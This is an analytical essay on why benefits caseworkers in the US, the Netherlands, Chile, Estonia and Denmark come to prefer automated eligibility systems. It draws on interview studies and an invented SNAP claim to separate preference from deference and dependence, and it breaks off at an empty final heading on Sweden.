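# Why frontline caseworkers come to prefer automated eligibility systems over manual review, and what that preference conceals

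## How benefit claims are decided by hand and by machine

Governments pay pensions, food assistance, child benefit and other support only to people who meet set conditions. Traditionally, caseworkers, the officials who handle individual claims, worked out whether each applicant met them. In this older method, called manual review, a person reads the file and works out eligibility without a result from a computer system. Since the 1960s agencies have moved more and more of the work to automated eligibility systems, which are software that applies a benefit's rules to a claimant's data and produces, or proposes, a decision to grant or refuse. The word "caseworker" also covers aid workers and other staff who only help people apply, and who encounter these systems differently from the officials who decide claims.

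Caseworkers who use an automated eligibility system often say they would rather keep it than go back to manual review. They mention speed, less paperwork and fewer mistakes. How informative that preference is depends on what caseworkers still do after the software produces a result, which varies a great deal between offices.

### One claim on paper

Denise Harmon, an invented claimant, lives with her two young children in one of the 48 contiguous US states. She earns $2,400 a month before tax, pays $1,300 for rent and utilities, and has $600 in savings. She applies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food assistance scheme that states run under federal rules.

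In an office that decides claims by hand, Harmon fills in a form and brings pay stubs, a lease and proof of identity. A caseworker interviews her and reads the documents. If one is missing, the caseworker writes to ask for it and puts the file aside. One of the pay stubs includes an overtime shift, so the caseworker has to judge whether the overtime is likely to recur and should count as income. Suppose the caseworker decides it isn't and leaves it out.

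The caseworker then checks gross income against the limit. The US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP* (2026), a memorandum of limits for the year from October 2026, sets it at $2,960 a month for a household of three, so Harmon passes. Next the caseworker subtracts deductions to get net income. *SNAP Benefits 2026*, a guide for applicants, lists deductions including 20 percent of earned income, a standard deduction and "excess" shelter costs, which are the part of rent and utilities above half of the income that remains after the other deductions. Finally, the caseworker subtracts 30 percent of net income, which the formula assumes the household can spend on food, from the maximum benefit of $808. The right-hand column below shows the same sheet with one error.

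| Step | Correct | Earned-income deduction forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Gross earnings | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 20 percent of earnings | −$480 | (omitted) |
| Standard deduction | −$217 | −$217 |
| Income before shelter costs | $1,703 | $2,183 |
| Excess shelter costs | −$448.50 | −$208.50 |
| Net income (limit $2,277) | $1,254.50 | $1,974.50 |
| 30 percent of net income, rounded up | $377 | $593 |
| Monthly benefit | $431 | $215 |

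The slip costs Harmon half her benefit. She still passes both income tests, and every later line follows correctly from the wrong one, so nothing on the sheet looks odd. A supervisor will catch the mistake by reworking the sum before signing it off, but probably not by glancing at the total.

### The same claim through software

Now Harmon applies online. Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025), which draws on interviews with 24 leaders from seven US states, describes what typically happens next. The system compares her answers with outside records, including Social Security data and the Work Number, a commercial database of jobs and wages. A "rules engine", which holds the policy rules as code, then does the calculations in the table. It will not omit the earned-income deduction if someone coded that deduction correctly.

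The Kansas Department for Children and Families (DCF) publishes its instructions to caseworkers. In *Running EDBC Non Medical* (EDBC is DCF's shorthand for determining eligibility and calculating the benefit), the caseworker picks a program and a month and clicks a button. The screen then displays either a dollar amount or the word "Failed", along with a status reason, a short code for why the claim was refused. The caseworker can open a summary of the income, resources and expenses behind the result, and then clicks "Accept" or "Cancel". Finally, the caseworker checks the notice to the claimant and writes a journal entry.

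An incomplete file triggers a warning. Under Kansas DCF's *EDBC Warning*, the caseworker determines whether the missing document matters for the decision and, if it does not, runs the rules without it.

Suppose that Harmon gave up a weekend job last month, but the wage database still lists it at $700 a month. Her recorded gross income is now $3,100, which is over the limit, and the screen shows "Failed". (Many states apply a higher gross limit; this one applies the ordinary federal figure.) The system has calculated correctly from outdated income, and the result is a wrongful denial, meaning a refusal or termination of benefits for someone who was entitled to them. Kansas DCF tells its caseworkers not to accept results "that may be wrong" and to cancel when a result is not what they expected. That is good advice, but it doesn't help a caseworker who opened the file at the results page and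 has no figure in mind from Harmon's pay stubs.

A mistake in the coded rules affects many more people than an outdated wage record. In 2023, according to Digital Government Hub, systems in 29 states were found to be checking renewals of public health insurance by household when the rules required a check on each person. Hundreds of thousands of children and some adults wrongly lost coverage. A forgetful caseworker's mistakes do less damage, but they are also less likely to show up as a pattern that anyone can find and correct.

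### Who actually decides

In some schemes the system decides claims alone. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe how this works for Dutch child benefit in *Automated Discretion*. The municipality registers a child's birth, and the register passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, where software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the software then decided 77 percent of cases. Officials decided the rest, either because the system had tagged the case as a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international side and the database lacked the necessary data. The benefit rises automatically when the child turns six and twelve, and parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

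Harmon's claim in Kansas is decided differently. The rules engine makes an initial determination and a caseworker makes the final one, which Digital Government Hub describes as the normal design in modernized US state systems. In any particular office, it is unclear how much the caseworker's confirmation adds. A caseworker's decision to depart from the system's result is called an override. An office with no overrides may have an excellent system, or its caseworkers may have stopped checking the results.

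Elsewhere the system only flags or advises. Zouridis and colleagues describe a Dutch network called System Risk Indication, in which a national agency linked files from several public bodies and passed on the names of people whose combined data pointed to a heightened risk. This gave officials a reason to open an enquiry, but they still had to work out the whole case themselves.

One office can mix all of these. Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, its last-resort income support. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) follows an application there step by step. The claimant logs in with an electronic identity, enters income and expenses, and books a meeting with a caseworker about finding work. A software robot then logs into the case system as a caseworker would, copies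 in the details and checks them against other agencies' records. According to municipal reports, the robot handled 85 percent of digital applications at least in part and 30 percent entirely. Refusals were harder to automate than grants because there are many grounds for refusing and the municipality has to justify the one it picks, so people still handled the complicated refusals.

Caseworkers' opinions of "the system" have to be read in light of how their office uses it. An official in the Dutch child benefit office may like the software because she no longer has to handle the easy cases, whereas a Kansas caseworker who likes it is using it on every case.

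### Coded rules, risk scores and language models

Most of the software described so far runs on coded rules, such as refusing a claim if gross income exceeds $2,960. The same data always produce the same result, and a caseworker can in principle check it by hand, though this can be difficult in practice. Zouridis and colleagues found that in the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax, even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules, because years of additions had embedded them in old software and even in the online forms.

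To build a statistical risk score, by contrast, analysts look through past cases for features that went along with fraud or error, then use them to estimate how likely the same problem is in a new case. If Harmon's score is 0.3, neither she nor her caseworker can redo a sum to show that it should have been zero. She may be entirely honest, and the score may still be a reasonable summary of people with similar records. A score should be judged by how often it is wrong across many cases and for whom, which is hard for a caseworker to tell from a single file.

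Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text in response to text. An office could use one to read a landlord's letter, summarize a file or draft a refusal. The model may produce different answers when run twice on the same file, and it can give fluent, plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Digital Government Hub notes that a state may be experimenting with generative AI, which includes language models, while other parts of its system still run on mainframe code in COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

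A finding about one technology may not hold for another. That caseworkers catch arithmetic errors in a rules engine is weak evidence that they would catch an unfair risk score or a confidently worded paragraph that misstates the law. The type of technology also does not determine how work is divided between computers and officials. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority's computer used coded rules to decide about 90 percent of income tax returns, and used other coded rules, for fraud risk, to select the rest for an official to examine. An agency could also use a statistical score to refuse claims without an official's review.

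### Where the discretion goes

The decision about Harmon's overtime was an exercise of discretion, an official's freedom to choose between outcomes within the rules. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of it. Lipsky uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public workers, such as teachers, police officers and welfare staff, who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over what those citizens get. They have far more cases than they can treat individually. Welfare regulations are so extensive and change so often that staff cannot apply them all, and they apply some selectively. Lipsky argues that the routines and shortcuts these workers invent to cope, added up over thousands of cases, "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

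Lipsky thought discretion would be hard to remove because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, the public wants some compassion for special circumstances along with impartiality, and discretion supports workers' self-regard. Lipsky wrote that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines. That argument is strong for teaching and policing but weaker for benefit claims, where much of the work is arithmetic like that in the table above.

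In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that large agencies of this kind had already become automated. Their main case is the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many of their applicants and judged each one personally, sometimes kindly and sometimes indefensibly. They gave women smaller grants on the theory that women could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could do without a grant. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Each automated step required the office to standardize the step before it. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law specified the assessment in such detail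 that clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials.

Bovens and Zouridis call the stage in which officials press buttons and type into forms a "screen-level bureaucracy". In the "system-level bureaucracy" that follows, officials no longer handle individual cases, except for complaints and appeals. They argue that discretion moves to the people who design the system, who must choose how to define vague terms and which databases to link. The designers of the student grants software, for example, had to choose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A programmer's odd reading of a rule affects every claimant rather than just one caseworker's clients, and claimants never meet the programmer.

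Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to agencies that make thousands of routine decisions under detailed law, and leave open what happens in nursing or policing. They also credit automation with gains, such as decisions that no longer depend on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car. But automation also makes decisions more rigid, because the form has no field for a circumstance that nobody foresaw.

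Other researchers doubt that frontline discretion shrinks as much as this suggests. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, reviewed a then-small literature and contrasted the "curtailment thesis" that technology reduces or removes frontline discretion with an "enablement thesis" that it gives frontline workers and citizens additional resources for action. For example, a caseworker who can see a claimant's work history and other benefits on one screen may be able to make a better case for granting the claim. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that a digital tool gave officials more information for assessing people, but that the officials used their discretion to take up only part of it and kept to their traditional way of dealing with clients. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite Dutch research in which discretion survived at the operational level but was concealed.

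These positions can be reconciled. In Harmon's case the software has taken over the calculation, which never involved much legitimate discretion. The overtime question remains because someone still has to choose which income figure to enter, but that choice now looks like data entry. A caseworker who tells an interviewer that the computer leaves no room for judgement may be right about how it calculates the result but forgetting the judgement involved in entering the income.

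### Preference, deference and dependence

Officials interviewed at Chile's social security institute said they liked the system. This is a stated preference, which is what people say they prefer when asked, as opposed to what they choose when they have a choice. It may also be an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available and so is little guide to the options that are gone. Lipsky described something close to this well before caseworkers had much software to adjust to. Workers who stay in overloaded agencies lower their expectations of themselves and their clients, and come to believe that clients receive the best that circumstances allow. An adaptive preference can still be correct. The system may be better than the paper files, which nobody under forty in the office has used, but the preference alone is poor evidence that it is.

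Preference is easy to confuse with deference and dependence. A caseworker who defers to the system accepts its result in a particular case without independent grounds for that result. An office is dependent when it can no longer do the work without the system.

Preference, deference and dependence can each occur without the other two, as three hypothetical responses to Harmon's wrongful "Failed" illustrate. In the first, a caseworker named Ortiz likes the software because it saves hours of typing, but notices that the pay stubs do not match the wage record, reworks the claim on paper and cancels the refusal. Ortiz prefers the software but does not defer to it, and the office could still manage by hand. In the second, Ortiz's colleague Brandt dislikes the software and would happily return to paper, but has forty files waiting and defers to it by clicking "Accept". In the third, staff in the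 next county also dislike the system, and they send every doubtful refusal to a state unit that recalculates it independently. They neither prefer the system nor defer to it, but their office depends on it because nobody there remembers how to work out a claim, and work stops when the server goes down.

State agencies, like caseworkers, can come to depend on an automated system. One state official told Digital Government Hub that the same company had run the state's eligibility system for more than 15 years and now held much of the knowledge about it, and that no other company had bid when the contract last came up. In such a state, caseworkers' opinion of manual review hardly matters, because the state would struggle even to change supplier.

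If a rules engine is right 99 times in 100 and a tired caseworker is right 95 times, accepting the engine's result will usually serve claimants well. Deference becomes a problem when the caseworker has evidence that the result is wrong but gives it too little weight, a tendency called automation bias. Experiments can test for it by planting wrong advice, which interviews cannot do. Bovens and Zouridis note an early sign of it in a footnote about a Dutch study from 2000 of software that helped officials apply the law. The legal quality of decisions rose strongly where the software covered the whole decision. Most of the errors came where it covered only part, because officials relied on it for the rest as well.

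## Interviews at Chile's social security institute

*Of rules and trust* (Galdames, 2023), a master's thesis submitted to Leiden University that January, predicted that the more aware officials are of having to answer for decisions, the less they will want software to make them. Nine interviews at the Instituto de Previsión Social, the agency that runs Chile's public pension system, suggested the opposite. The officials gave many reasons for liking their software, but they also described working conditions that make those reasons harder to take at face value.

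### What the study looked at

The institute had over 2,500 employees and more than 140 branch offices. Galdames studied two of its benefits. The Benefit for Born Child adds a bonus to a woman's pension for each child she has borne or adopted. The Death Grant covers funeral costs and is worth three minimum-wage payments. Families and funeral homes usually claim it at a branch.

In both cases software uses coded rules to check the application against up to 94 criteria, such as income limits, membership of a private pension fund, and other benefits that would rule the claim out. Pension funds, insurers, the civil registry and the tax authority supply the data. For the Benefit for Born Child, outside bodies must send their records by the seventh working day of the month. The institute loads them around mid-month, and the software then codes each application as a candidate for granting or rejection.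 Grant analysts, caseworkers with the power to decide claims, go through the codes in batches, query inconsistent records, and then grant the claim, reject it or leave it pending. For the Death Grant, branch staff enter the application and the branch manager approves it before payment. An official makes the final decision on both benefits, much as in Kansas.

Galdames interviewed nine people between 30 November and 12 December 2022. Four held operative posts, three as grant analysts and one as the technician who maintains the coded rules. Three were managers, and two headed departments, with staffs of 19 and 151. None of the nine worked at a branch counter.

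The reasoning behind the hypothesis was that officials who know they may have to answer for a decision will feel responsible for the software used to make it, and so will want to understand the software and be able to change its results. But eligibility software is hard to understand and leaves officials little discretion, so they would grow wary of it and blame one another when it went wrong. Galdames looked for three signs that an official viewed the system favorably: not contesting its results, trusting it, and preferring it to a person doing the same work.

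The interviews supported most of this reasoning. The officials could say who supervised them, up to the Superintendency of Pensions, the regulator whose rules the software encodes. They had little discretion, most could not explain how the software worked, and they held other people responsible for faults, but they still liked the system. Galdames had expected the department heads to be more enthusiastic about it than the analysts who dealt with the results all day, but found no real difference between the ranks.

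All nine officials knew they were accountable for the system's decisions, and all nine viewed it favourably. Having to answer for a system's decisions is therefore not enough to put officials off it, but without unaware officials for comparison, the interviews cannot establish whether awareness makes officials like software more or less. Galdames accepts that there may be no relationship, since people tend to be comfortable with software for tasks like this one, which involve applying fixed criteria to records.

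### Why they liked it

Interviewees often mentioned speed. Before Chile reformed its pensions in 2008, analysts received a daily quota of files and worked through them one at a time. The Death Grant stayed on paper until its system was introduced in 2018. A large funeral home might bring in 100 applications in a day, and branches shared spreadsheets to stop one from claiming twice at different offices. The manager who leads the technical work on that system said "it's much faster to process an application" now. A department head added that branch staff had come to accept the system partly because it "creates less administrative workload". Both were speaking for branch staff, whom Galdames did not interview, and the manager was answering a question about whether the system made the job easier. Their claim is still easy to believe, because anyone in a branch could see the stacks of paper disappear.

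One grant analyst cited fewer mistakes as a reason for preferring the automated system, recalling the early years: "It was all very manual, so there were a lot of errors." This deserves some weight because the analyst had worked both with and without the software. But the 2008 reform also obliged pension funds, insurers and public bodies to send the institute their data, which officials had previously requested by letter. Someone reviewing files by hand today would have the same data, and would presumably make fewer mistakes than an analyst did in 2008. Officials who compare today's software with the manual review they remember may be crediting the software with improvements that came from the data-sharing law.

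Another analyst liked the codes because they were "a super friendly way to summarize so much information about a person". Such a summary helps when there are up to 94 criteria to keep in mind, although this analyst sometimes needed a crib sheet for the codes.

The technician said that staff could "devote effort to other kinds of problems" because they no longer had to worry about whether the eligibility result was correct. Officials mentioned reading new legislation, chasing outside bodies for data and serving more people at the branches. This work is useful, but staff who no longer worry about whether a result is correct also seem to be deferring to the system.

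The last reason for preferring the system was the security of working within an audited procedure. The Superintendency, the institute's own auditors and its comptroller's office all examined the process regularly. One analyst found the audits "useful for us to see if we are working well", and a department head liked to tell staff that procedures exist "to take care of the civil servant". An official who has followed an audited procedure can defend a decision that turns out badly more easily than a caseworker who relied on her own reading of a paper file. This is a sensible reason for officials to prefer the system, but it concerns their own safety rather than the claimant's.

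### The five-day target and the missing alternative

The software saved time but did not leave the office with any to spare. The technician had five days to deliver results and was appraised mainly on questions like "Did you go over the five days?" The technician said "we are subordinated to time more than to the eligibility process itself", and that there was hardly time to look for problems beyond the established checks. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that automation frees staff for other kinds of problems, unless most of the freed time goes into processing more applications.

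The five days cover only one stage of the work, so officials can truthfully describe it as fast while claimants wait much longer. One grant analyst described a goal of 27 days for granting a benefit. According to Dipres, Chile's budget office, processing times for the Benefit for Born Child averaged 26.38 days across 87,994 applications in one year and 27.02 days across 123,848 in another.

The officials also had no other way of working. For a while after the reform, the institute used manual and automated methods together. Then government commitments to digitize, and later a surge of online applications during the pandemic, led it to drop the manual method. A department head said staff had stopped questioning the system: "since there is only one, there is no longer any conflict". A manager said the office could not work without it, and the technician said the job was impossible to do by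 hand. With about 70,000 applications reaching the back office every month, they were probably right, and the office would depend on the system even if its staff disliked it.

Galdames wrote in the thesis that saying officials "preferred" the system was "perhaps too broad of a claim", because several of them admitted to having no alternative. Galdames also doubted that the lack of alternatives fully explained why they liked it. This seems fair, since the longer-serving officials had done the job by hand and could say what was wrong with the manual process. Galdames therefore gave more weight to the officials' statements of trust than to their statements of preference. But trust can adapt to circumstances too, because someone who cannot do the job without a particular tool has a strong motive to believe that it works.

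### "Inconsistencies"

Officials of every rank told Galdames that the system did not make errors. They used other terms for problems, such as "edge cases", "anomalies" and "casuistry". A manager explained that when a pension fund sends incorrect data, "It is not an error; it is an inconsistency". A technician's team had a saying that eligibility is always okay.

The distinction has some merit. When software applies the right rule to a wrong record, as it did with Denise Harmon's outdated wages, the error is in the record and someone has to correct it at the source. The institute's analysts did follow up on such errors. One recalled that the national treasury once reported some pensions at implausibly high amounts. Staff noticed the figures and contacted the treasury, which corrected them, apparently on the same day.

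Calling a problem an inconsistency assigns blame before anyone has investigated. Officials blamed the pension funds, the insurers and the civil registry, and a department head said the institute was not responsible because it had no way to validate the data it received. But pension fund staff do not decide the claim. Meanwhile, the application sits unresolved, sometimes for months, and the claimant has no reason to care which database is wrong. An office that counts only its own miscalculations can truthfully report almost no errors, and official error rates have the same problem.

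Galdames writes that officials categorically rejected the idea of errors, but some of the interview extracts in the appendix show officials acknowledging them. The coordinator for the Death Grant said that the institute had paid some funeral homes too much and that this "was a system error". The technical manager said that auditors had found several flaws in the same system in 2019. Even the technician, who was as loyal to the software as anyone, said that staff correct errors in it as soon as they find them. The denials came mostly from people who worked on the Benefit for Born Child. The managers who handled the Death Grant day to day were more willing to admit that software can be wrong; the grant's rules were changing at the time of the interviews.

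### The people who understand the rules

When Galdames asked who would have to explain or justify the system's decisions, every interviewee eventually pointed to the IT staff. For the Benefit for Born Child, this meant in practice the technician. The eligibility rules are in a program that takes a person's identity number and a date, gathers the relevant records and works out a code. According to a grant analyst, the technician was the only person who modified it. The institute had recognized this as a risk and assigned other people to learn the program, but they had not yet started. A manager whose unit granted benefits based on the codes had "no idea" how the technicians verified the data behind them.

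Several officials thought the central IT Division should be in charge. The technician agreed, but said that "IT never understood the business rules" and so had never taken over the program, leaving the benefits staff to maintain it. Galdames interviewed nobody from the IT Division and lists this among the weaknesses of the thesis.

The analysts kept some of their expertise. One said they knew the rules for the Benefit for Born Child perfectly, and the regulator publishes those rules in a compendium that anyone in the office can consult. Analysts could also change a code, for example when new residency information showed that an applicant did not qualify. But they could not read the program to confirm that it matched the compendium. For that they relied on the technician, on testing new versions before release, and on someone in another department noticing that a payment looked odd.

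### Eligible people whom the Death Grant system left out

In 2022 Chile introduced the Guaranteed Universal Pension, a benefit that does not depend on past contributions, and the new law relaxed the conditions for help with funeral costs. The rules in the Death Grant software no longer matched the law, and the manager on the technical side said "many cases were left out".

The coordinator gave the example of a woman who dies after receiving a survivor's pension from a private pension fund, based on her late husband's contributions. She never belonged to the private system, so her family can claim the grant from the institute. But when a branch official types in her identity number, the software finds a payment from a private fund, treats her as a member and blocks the application.

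Staff had a way around this. A branch official who believed that the family was entitled could send the case to the coordinator, who checked the records and, if satisfied, told the IT staff to load the application through the back end. The coordinator turned many of these requests down. The technical manager estimated that 20 to 30 requests a day came in as support tickets. An update with new rules was due the following week, and the coordinator expected it to cut such cases by about 80 percent.

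Galdames found no official who reported rejecting the system outright, and counts these cases as only mild evidence of disagreement with it. But an official who decides the software is wrong and has a colleague force the application through has overridden it, whatever the office calls the procedure. In this sense, staff were overriding the Death Grant system every working day while still speaking well of it. Perhaps they could do both because the workaround let them help the families they noticed without having to conclude that much was wrong with the software.

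The workaround helped only families whose branch official knew the new law well enough to suspect a mistake. An official who accepted the system's result would have sent the family home. Galdames gives no count of these wrongful denials, and the institute probably couldn't have produced one, because a blocked application that nobody queries looks the same as a correct refusal.

### Checking as routine and audits as a source of trust

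Officials at the institute check the system's results every day, yet insist that it is never wrong. Galdames explains this using a scale of attitudes from Zerilli and colleagues, which runs from "loafing", where a person accepts everything the software produces, to "opposition", where the person accepts nothing. In the early years the institute was close to loafing. Staff "relied a hundred percent on what they gave us", a manager recalled, and loaded the results without further analysis. As the department grew and took on more benefits, checking became part of people's jobs. Galdames calls the result "institutionalized vigilance", meaning that officials check because the procedure requires it, whatever they personally feel about the software.

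This idea is useful because it means an interviewer cannot infer from an official's trust that the official has stopped checking. Routine checks, however, catch only the problems their designers had in mind. An analyst who compares a code with the claimant's pension record may notice that the two disagree, or that an amount has jumped since last month, as happened with the treasury's figures. The same comparison will not show that the record is missing something, or that the program applies last year's law to everyone. Galdames did not collect figures on how often analysts changed a result, so the interviews do not show whether the checking was thorough or a formality.

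Galdames suggests that officials trusted software most of them did not understand because they knew how it was overseen. They knew the law on which its rules were based, that outside bodies had a legal duty to supply the data, that auditors visited regularly, and whom to ask when something looked wrong. Galdames calls this the "tightness" of the chain of accountability, and suggests that it let officials "hold the algorithm to account by proxy".

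Whether such trust is justified depends on what the auditors examine and what they find. Auditors discovered that the institute was still issuing payments to people who had not collected them for months, and after consulting the Superintendency, the office learned that it could suspend those payments. In the Death Grant system, they found five overpayments and some of the blocked applications that the coordinator had been handling by hand. These discoveries are a reason to trust an audited system. The technician's claim that auditors had never found a problem with eligibility may have been true of the software for the Benefit for Born Child, but an official who assumed the same of the Death Grant would have been mistaken.

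The auditors may also have found some kinds of error more easily than others. One manager said that "the focus of any audit is that the money is well spent". A grant analyst said that the auditors also examined rejections. Even so, auditors can sample overpayments from transaction records, but they may have no record of a family that gives up at the counter.

Galdames rightly presents the role of audits as a possible explanation rather than a finding. The idea emerged from the interviews, so the same interviews cannot also test it. Officials whom auditors visit several times a year may have learned to speak well of audits. A better test would compare two offices with similar software, only one of which faces frequent audits. Galdames also warns that trust can turn into overreliance, particularly where each official sticks to one specialized task and nobody checks the whole.

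### How much nine interviews can establish

Interviews like these are good for finding out what reasons officials have and how those reasons fit into their working day. They are a poor guide to how common the reasons are, and they cannot establish that the software made fewer mistakes than people did. Galdames had no error counts, workplace observations or interviews with claimants.

The choice of institution probably made favourable answers more likely. Galdames picked the institute partly because of its reputation for reliable service. It had also volunteered its two systems for a pilot project on transparency, and Galdames acknowledges that its officials may have been more willing than most to discuss and adapt to change. One student did both the interviewing and the analysis, and submitted the thesis only 25 days after the last interview. The published version omits the full transcripts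 but prints long extracts, and to Galdames's credit, these include remarks that complicate the thesis's conclusions.

The results also concern software that applies fixed legal criteria. Galdames expects officials to object more to predictive systems or to software used for morally difficult decisions. An official who trusts a program because it implements a law she knows would not have that reason to trust a risk score. Further studies would be needed to learn whether caseworkers under other rules and in other countries give the same reasons.

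### The institute since the interviews

When Galdames was writing, Chile's Council for Transparency, which oversees access to government information, was drafting an instruction that would have legally required agencies to disclose how their decision systems work. Galdames expected it to take effect in 2023, but in 2024 the Council issued recommendations instead. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) examined how far agencies had followed them. The Council sent information requests to 18 agencies, and nine replied that they used automated or semi-automated decision systems. Six of those nine had not added the recommended section about these systems to their transparency pages.

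According to *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026), Radio Nuevo Mundo's summary of the review, the institute reported having such a system for the Guaranteed Universal Pension but was one of five agencies that did not hand over everything the Council had asked for. The requests covered manuals, outside contractors, audits and data protection, and the summary does not specify what the institute left out. This matters for Galdames's idea that officials inside the institute could trust the software because they knew auditors had examined it. Claimants can trust it for the same reason only if they can find out what the auditors examined and found.

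Regulators have continued to find faults in the institute's payments. SUSESO, the social security regulator, which is separate from the Superintendency of Pensions, checked payments of a family bonus created in 2019. Its report, *Fiscalización a la rendición del Gasto del Bono Extraordinario de Apoyo Familiar* (2025), lists 461 beneficiaries, and 213 people on whose account a bonus was due, who had died before the date on the payment document. Officials at the institute might well call these cases inconsistencies, and the institute promised to correct them. The bonus was not one of the two benefits that Galdames studied, and SUSESO does not say whether software, staff or late death records caused the problem.

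Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Gobierno publica circular que fomenta uso responsable de herramientas de inteligencia artificial* (2023) quotes an official who praised the institute for its use of AI and other new technology. The official said one priority was to find people who were entitled to the Guaranteed Universal Pension or a family payment but had not received it. This was a statement of intent, not a measured result, and it was made while the government was promoting its AI policy. Still, such a search could reach people who never get to a caseworker, and whom even a careful analyst checking applications would not see.

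## Interviews in other countries: who prefers automation and who objects

The nine Chilean officials all applied fixed legal criteria, so their approval of the software is a poor guide to the views of staff who have to judge a person's circumstances. Huynh (2025) interviewed both kinds of staff in Estonia and Denmark for *Front-Line Public Servants’ Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*. All ten liked the software they already had but disagreed about whether it should take over more of the work.

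### Benefits staff in Estonia

Huynh sent more than 900 emails between December 2024 and May 2025 to find those ten people. Eight worked in Estonia, for the national social insurance and unemployment agencies or for the cities of Tallinn and Pärnu. The other two worked at the Danish Agency of Family Law, which handles child custody. Seven of the ten provided social services, such as housing for homeless people, help for people with disabilities or job counselling, although one of the seven also dealt with disability benefits. Only three, all in Estonia, worked purely on benefits.

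Each interviewee first ranked the values that mattered most in the job, with a list of 15 (justice, privacy, efficiency and so on) as a prompt. Huynh then described a future with much more automation and AI, and asked which of those values this would promote and which it would harm. This is a better question than whether people like their current system, because it makes them consider what they might lose. Still, the answers are stated preferences about something most interviewees had never tried.

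The benefits staff decide claims, or confirm the software's decisions, under coded rules. For parental benefit, the software uses state databases to work out an offer and sends it to the parents. An official looks at the case only if data are missing or look odd. For work ability benefits, which go to people whose health limits the work they can do, an official reviews all the software's results on the first of each month and approves or corrects them.

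These officials were mostly open to more automation, as long as people oversaw it. Speed was one reason. One interviewee said that benefit decisions now typically took three to five days, down from several weeks five to seven years earlier. Another said that a team of 70 handled about 200,000 applications for family benefits a year, or roughly 13 per person per working day.

They also liked that software follows the rules. One specialist described colleagues as "justice fighters", who care more about whether a person has a right to money than about whether they get it. Someone who sees the job this way has little reason to resent a program that applies the law strictly. Several also thought that software protects privacy because machines, as one put it, "don't tell your story in a bar".

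The third reason was fewer mistakes. An official working on work ability benefits put the system's accuracy at 99 percent. This estimate deserves some weight because officials in that scheme check every result. In family benefits, officials mostly learn of mistakes when a parent complains or a specialist runs an audit, so a similar estimate there would be much less reliable. One specialist recalled ten people phoning within an hour to report a problem. A review then found 2,000 similar cases. Like the officials in Chile, the interviewees mostly blamed faults on bad data or human error rather than on the software.

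Benefits staff also expected software to treat people more equally because it has no prejudices. That is plausible where the software applies the same rule to equally good data. But family benefits in Estonia are fully automated only when the parents and children are Estonian citizens living in the country. Other families wait for an official to assess their applications by hand, and miss most of the gain in speed. The staff knew this, and some saw it as a reason to automate the remaining cases.

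### Services staff and the facts no database holds

The services staff were glad to have software that looked people up, gathered records and, in some jobs, suggested the next step. Most wanted it to do no more than that, because they often needed facts that no database held. A specialist in disability services explained that two people with the same medical condition can need quite different help if one lives in a step-free home and the other on a fifth floor with no lift. Someone has to visit to find out. A job counsellor had a client with a strong CV who kept missing interviews, and she learned only by talking to him that he was too anxious to go.

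Some of their examples are weaker than others as arguments against automation. A housing specialist described a client who earns €800 a month and wants a flat that costs €400. Software might rate the flat as affordable and miss the deposit and agency fee, which bring the upfront cost to €1,200. A programmer could fix this mistake by adding a field for upfront costs. Adding a field would not solve the problem a Danish custody specialist raised. She or he described a parent reporting that the other parent drinks seven beers a week, and asked, "is that really abuse or addiction?" A program could apply a limit of six or eight, but someone would still have to justify the limit.

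Services staff also worried about losing the freedom to be lenient. One specialist admitted that "sometimes I don't follow the rules". Clients who missed a deadline were supposed to be sanctioned unless they could prove they had a good reason, but when she believed someone was having a hard time, she set a new deadline without asking for proof. Her clients were probably better off, but such discretion depends on which official a client gets, and benefits staff would call it unfair to another client who was sanctioned for the same thing.

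According to Huynh's summary, Kvakic and Larsson (2024) found that digital tools in Norway also created new forms of discretion, as caseworkers contacted clients through social media and interpreted the information flexibly.

The job counsellors in Estonia also worked with a statistical score. The unemployment agency's OTT system uses machine learning to estimate how likely a job seeker is to find work within 180 days. Counsellors use the score to decide who needs the most support, and they can override it. In feedback data that Huynh cites, counsellors agreed with the scores 93 percent of the time. Those who disagree have to explain why, so the true figure may be lower. Still, these counsellors had strong views about the limits of software, and they seem to have accepted a prediction that guided their help without deciding anyone's claim.

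Huynh attributes the split between the two groups to the kinds of decisions they make. Benefits staff take data the state already holds and apply criteria spelled out in law. Services staff work with criteria that vary between municipalities and change often, and they have to collect much of the information themselves. Benefits staff understood efficiency as getting through many applications quickly and without errors, which software is good at, while services staff understood it as getting the best result for a client with limited money and time.

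Estonian pensions show that automation needs digital records as well as clear rules. The criteria are straightforward, but officials still calculate pensions by hand because many applicants' employment records date from the Soviet era and exist only on paper, in handwritten Russian. One interviewee thought automation would become feasible in 30 or 40 years, when people whose working lives are in the databases retire.

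The explanation is sensible, but it rests on interviews with only three benefits officials. One of them, a manager, worried that officials would be unable to explain decisions made by more complex AI, and one other interviewee also had doubts about further automation. Huynh interviewed in English, which put some people off, and coded all the answers alone. Both countries have good public databases and high trust in government, so staff elsewhere may be warier.

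### One Swedish benefit, two uses of the saved time

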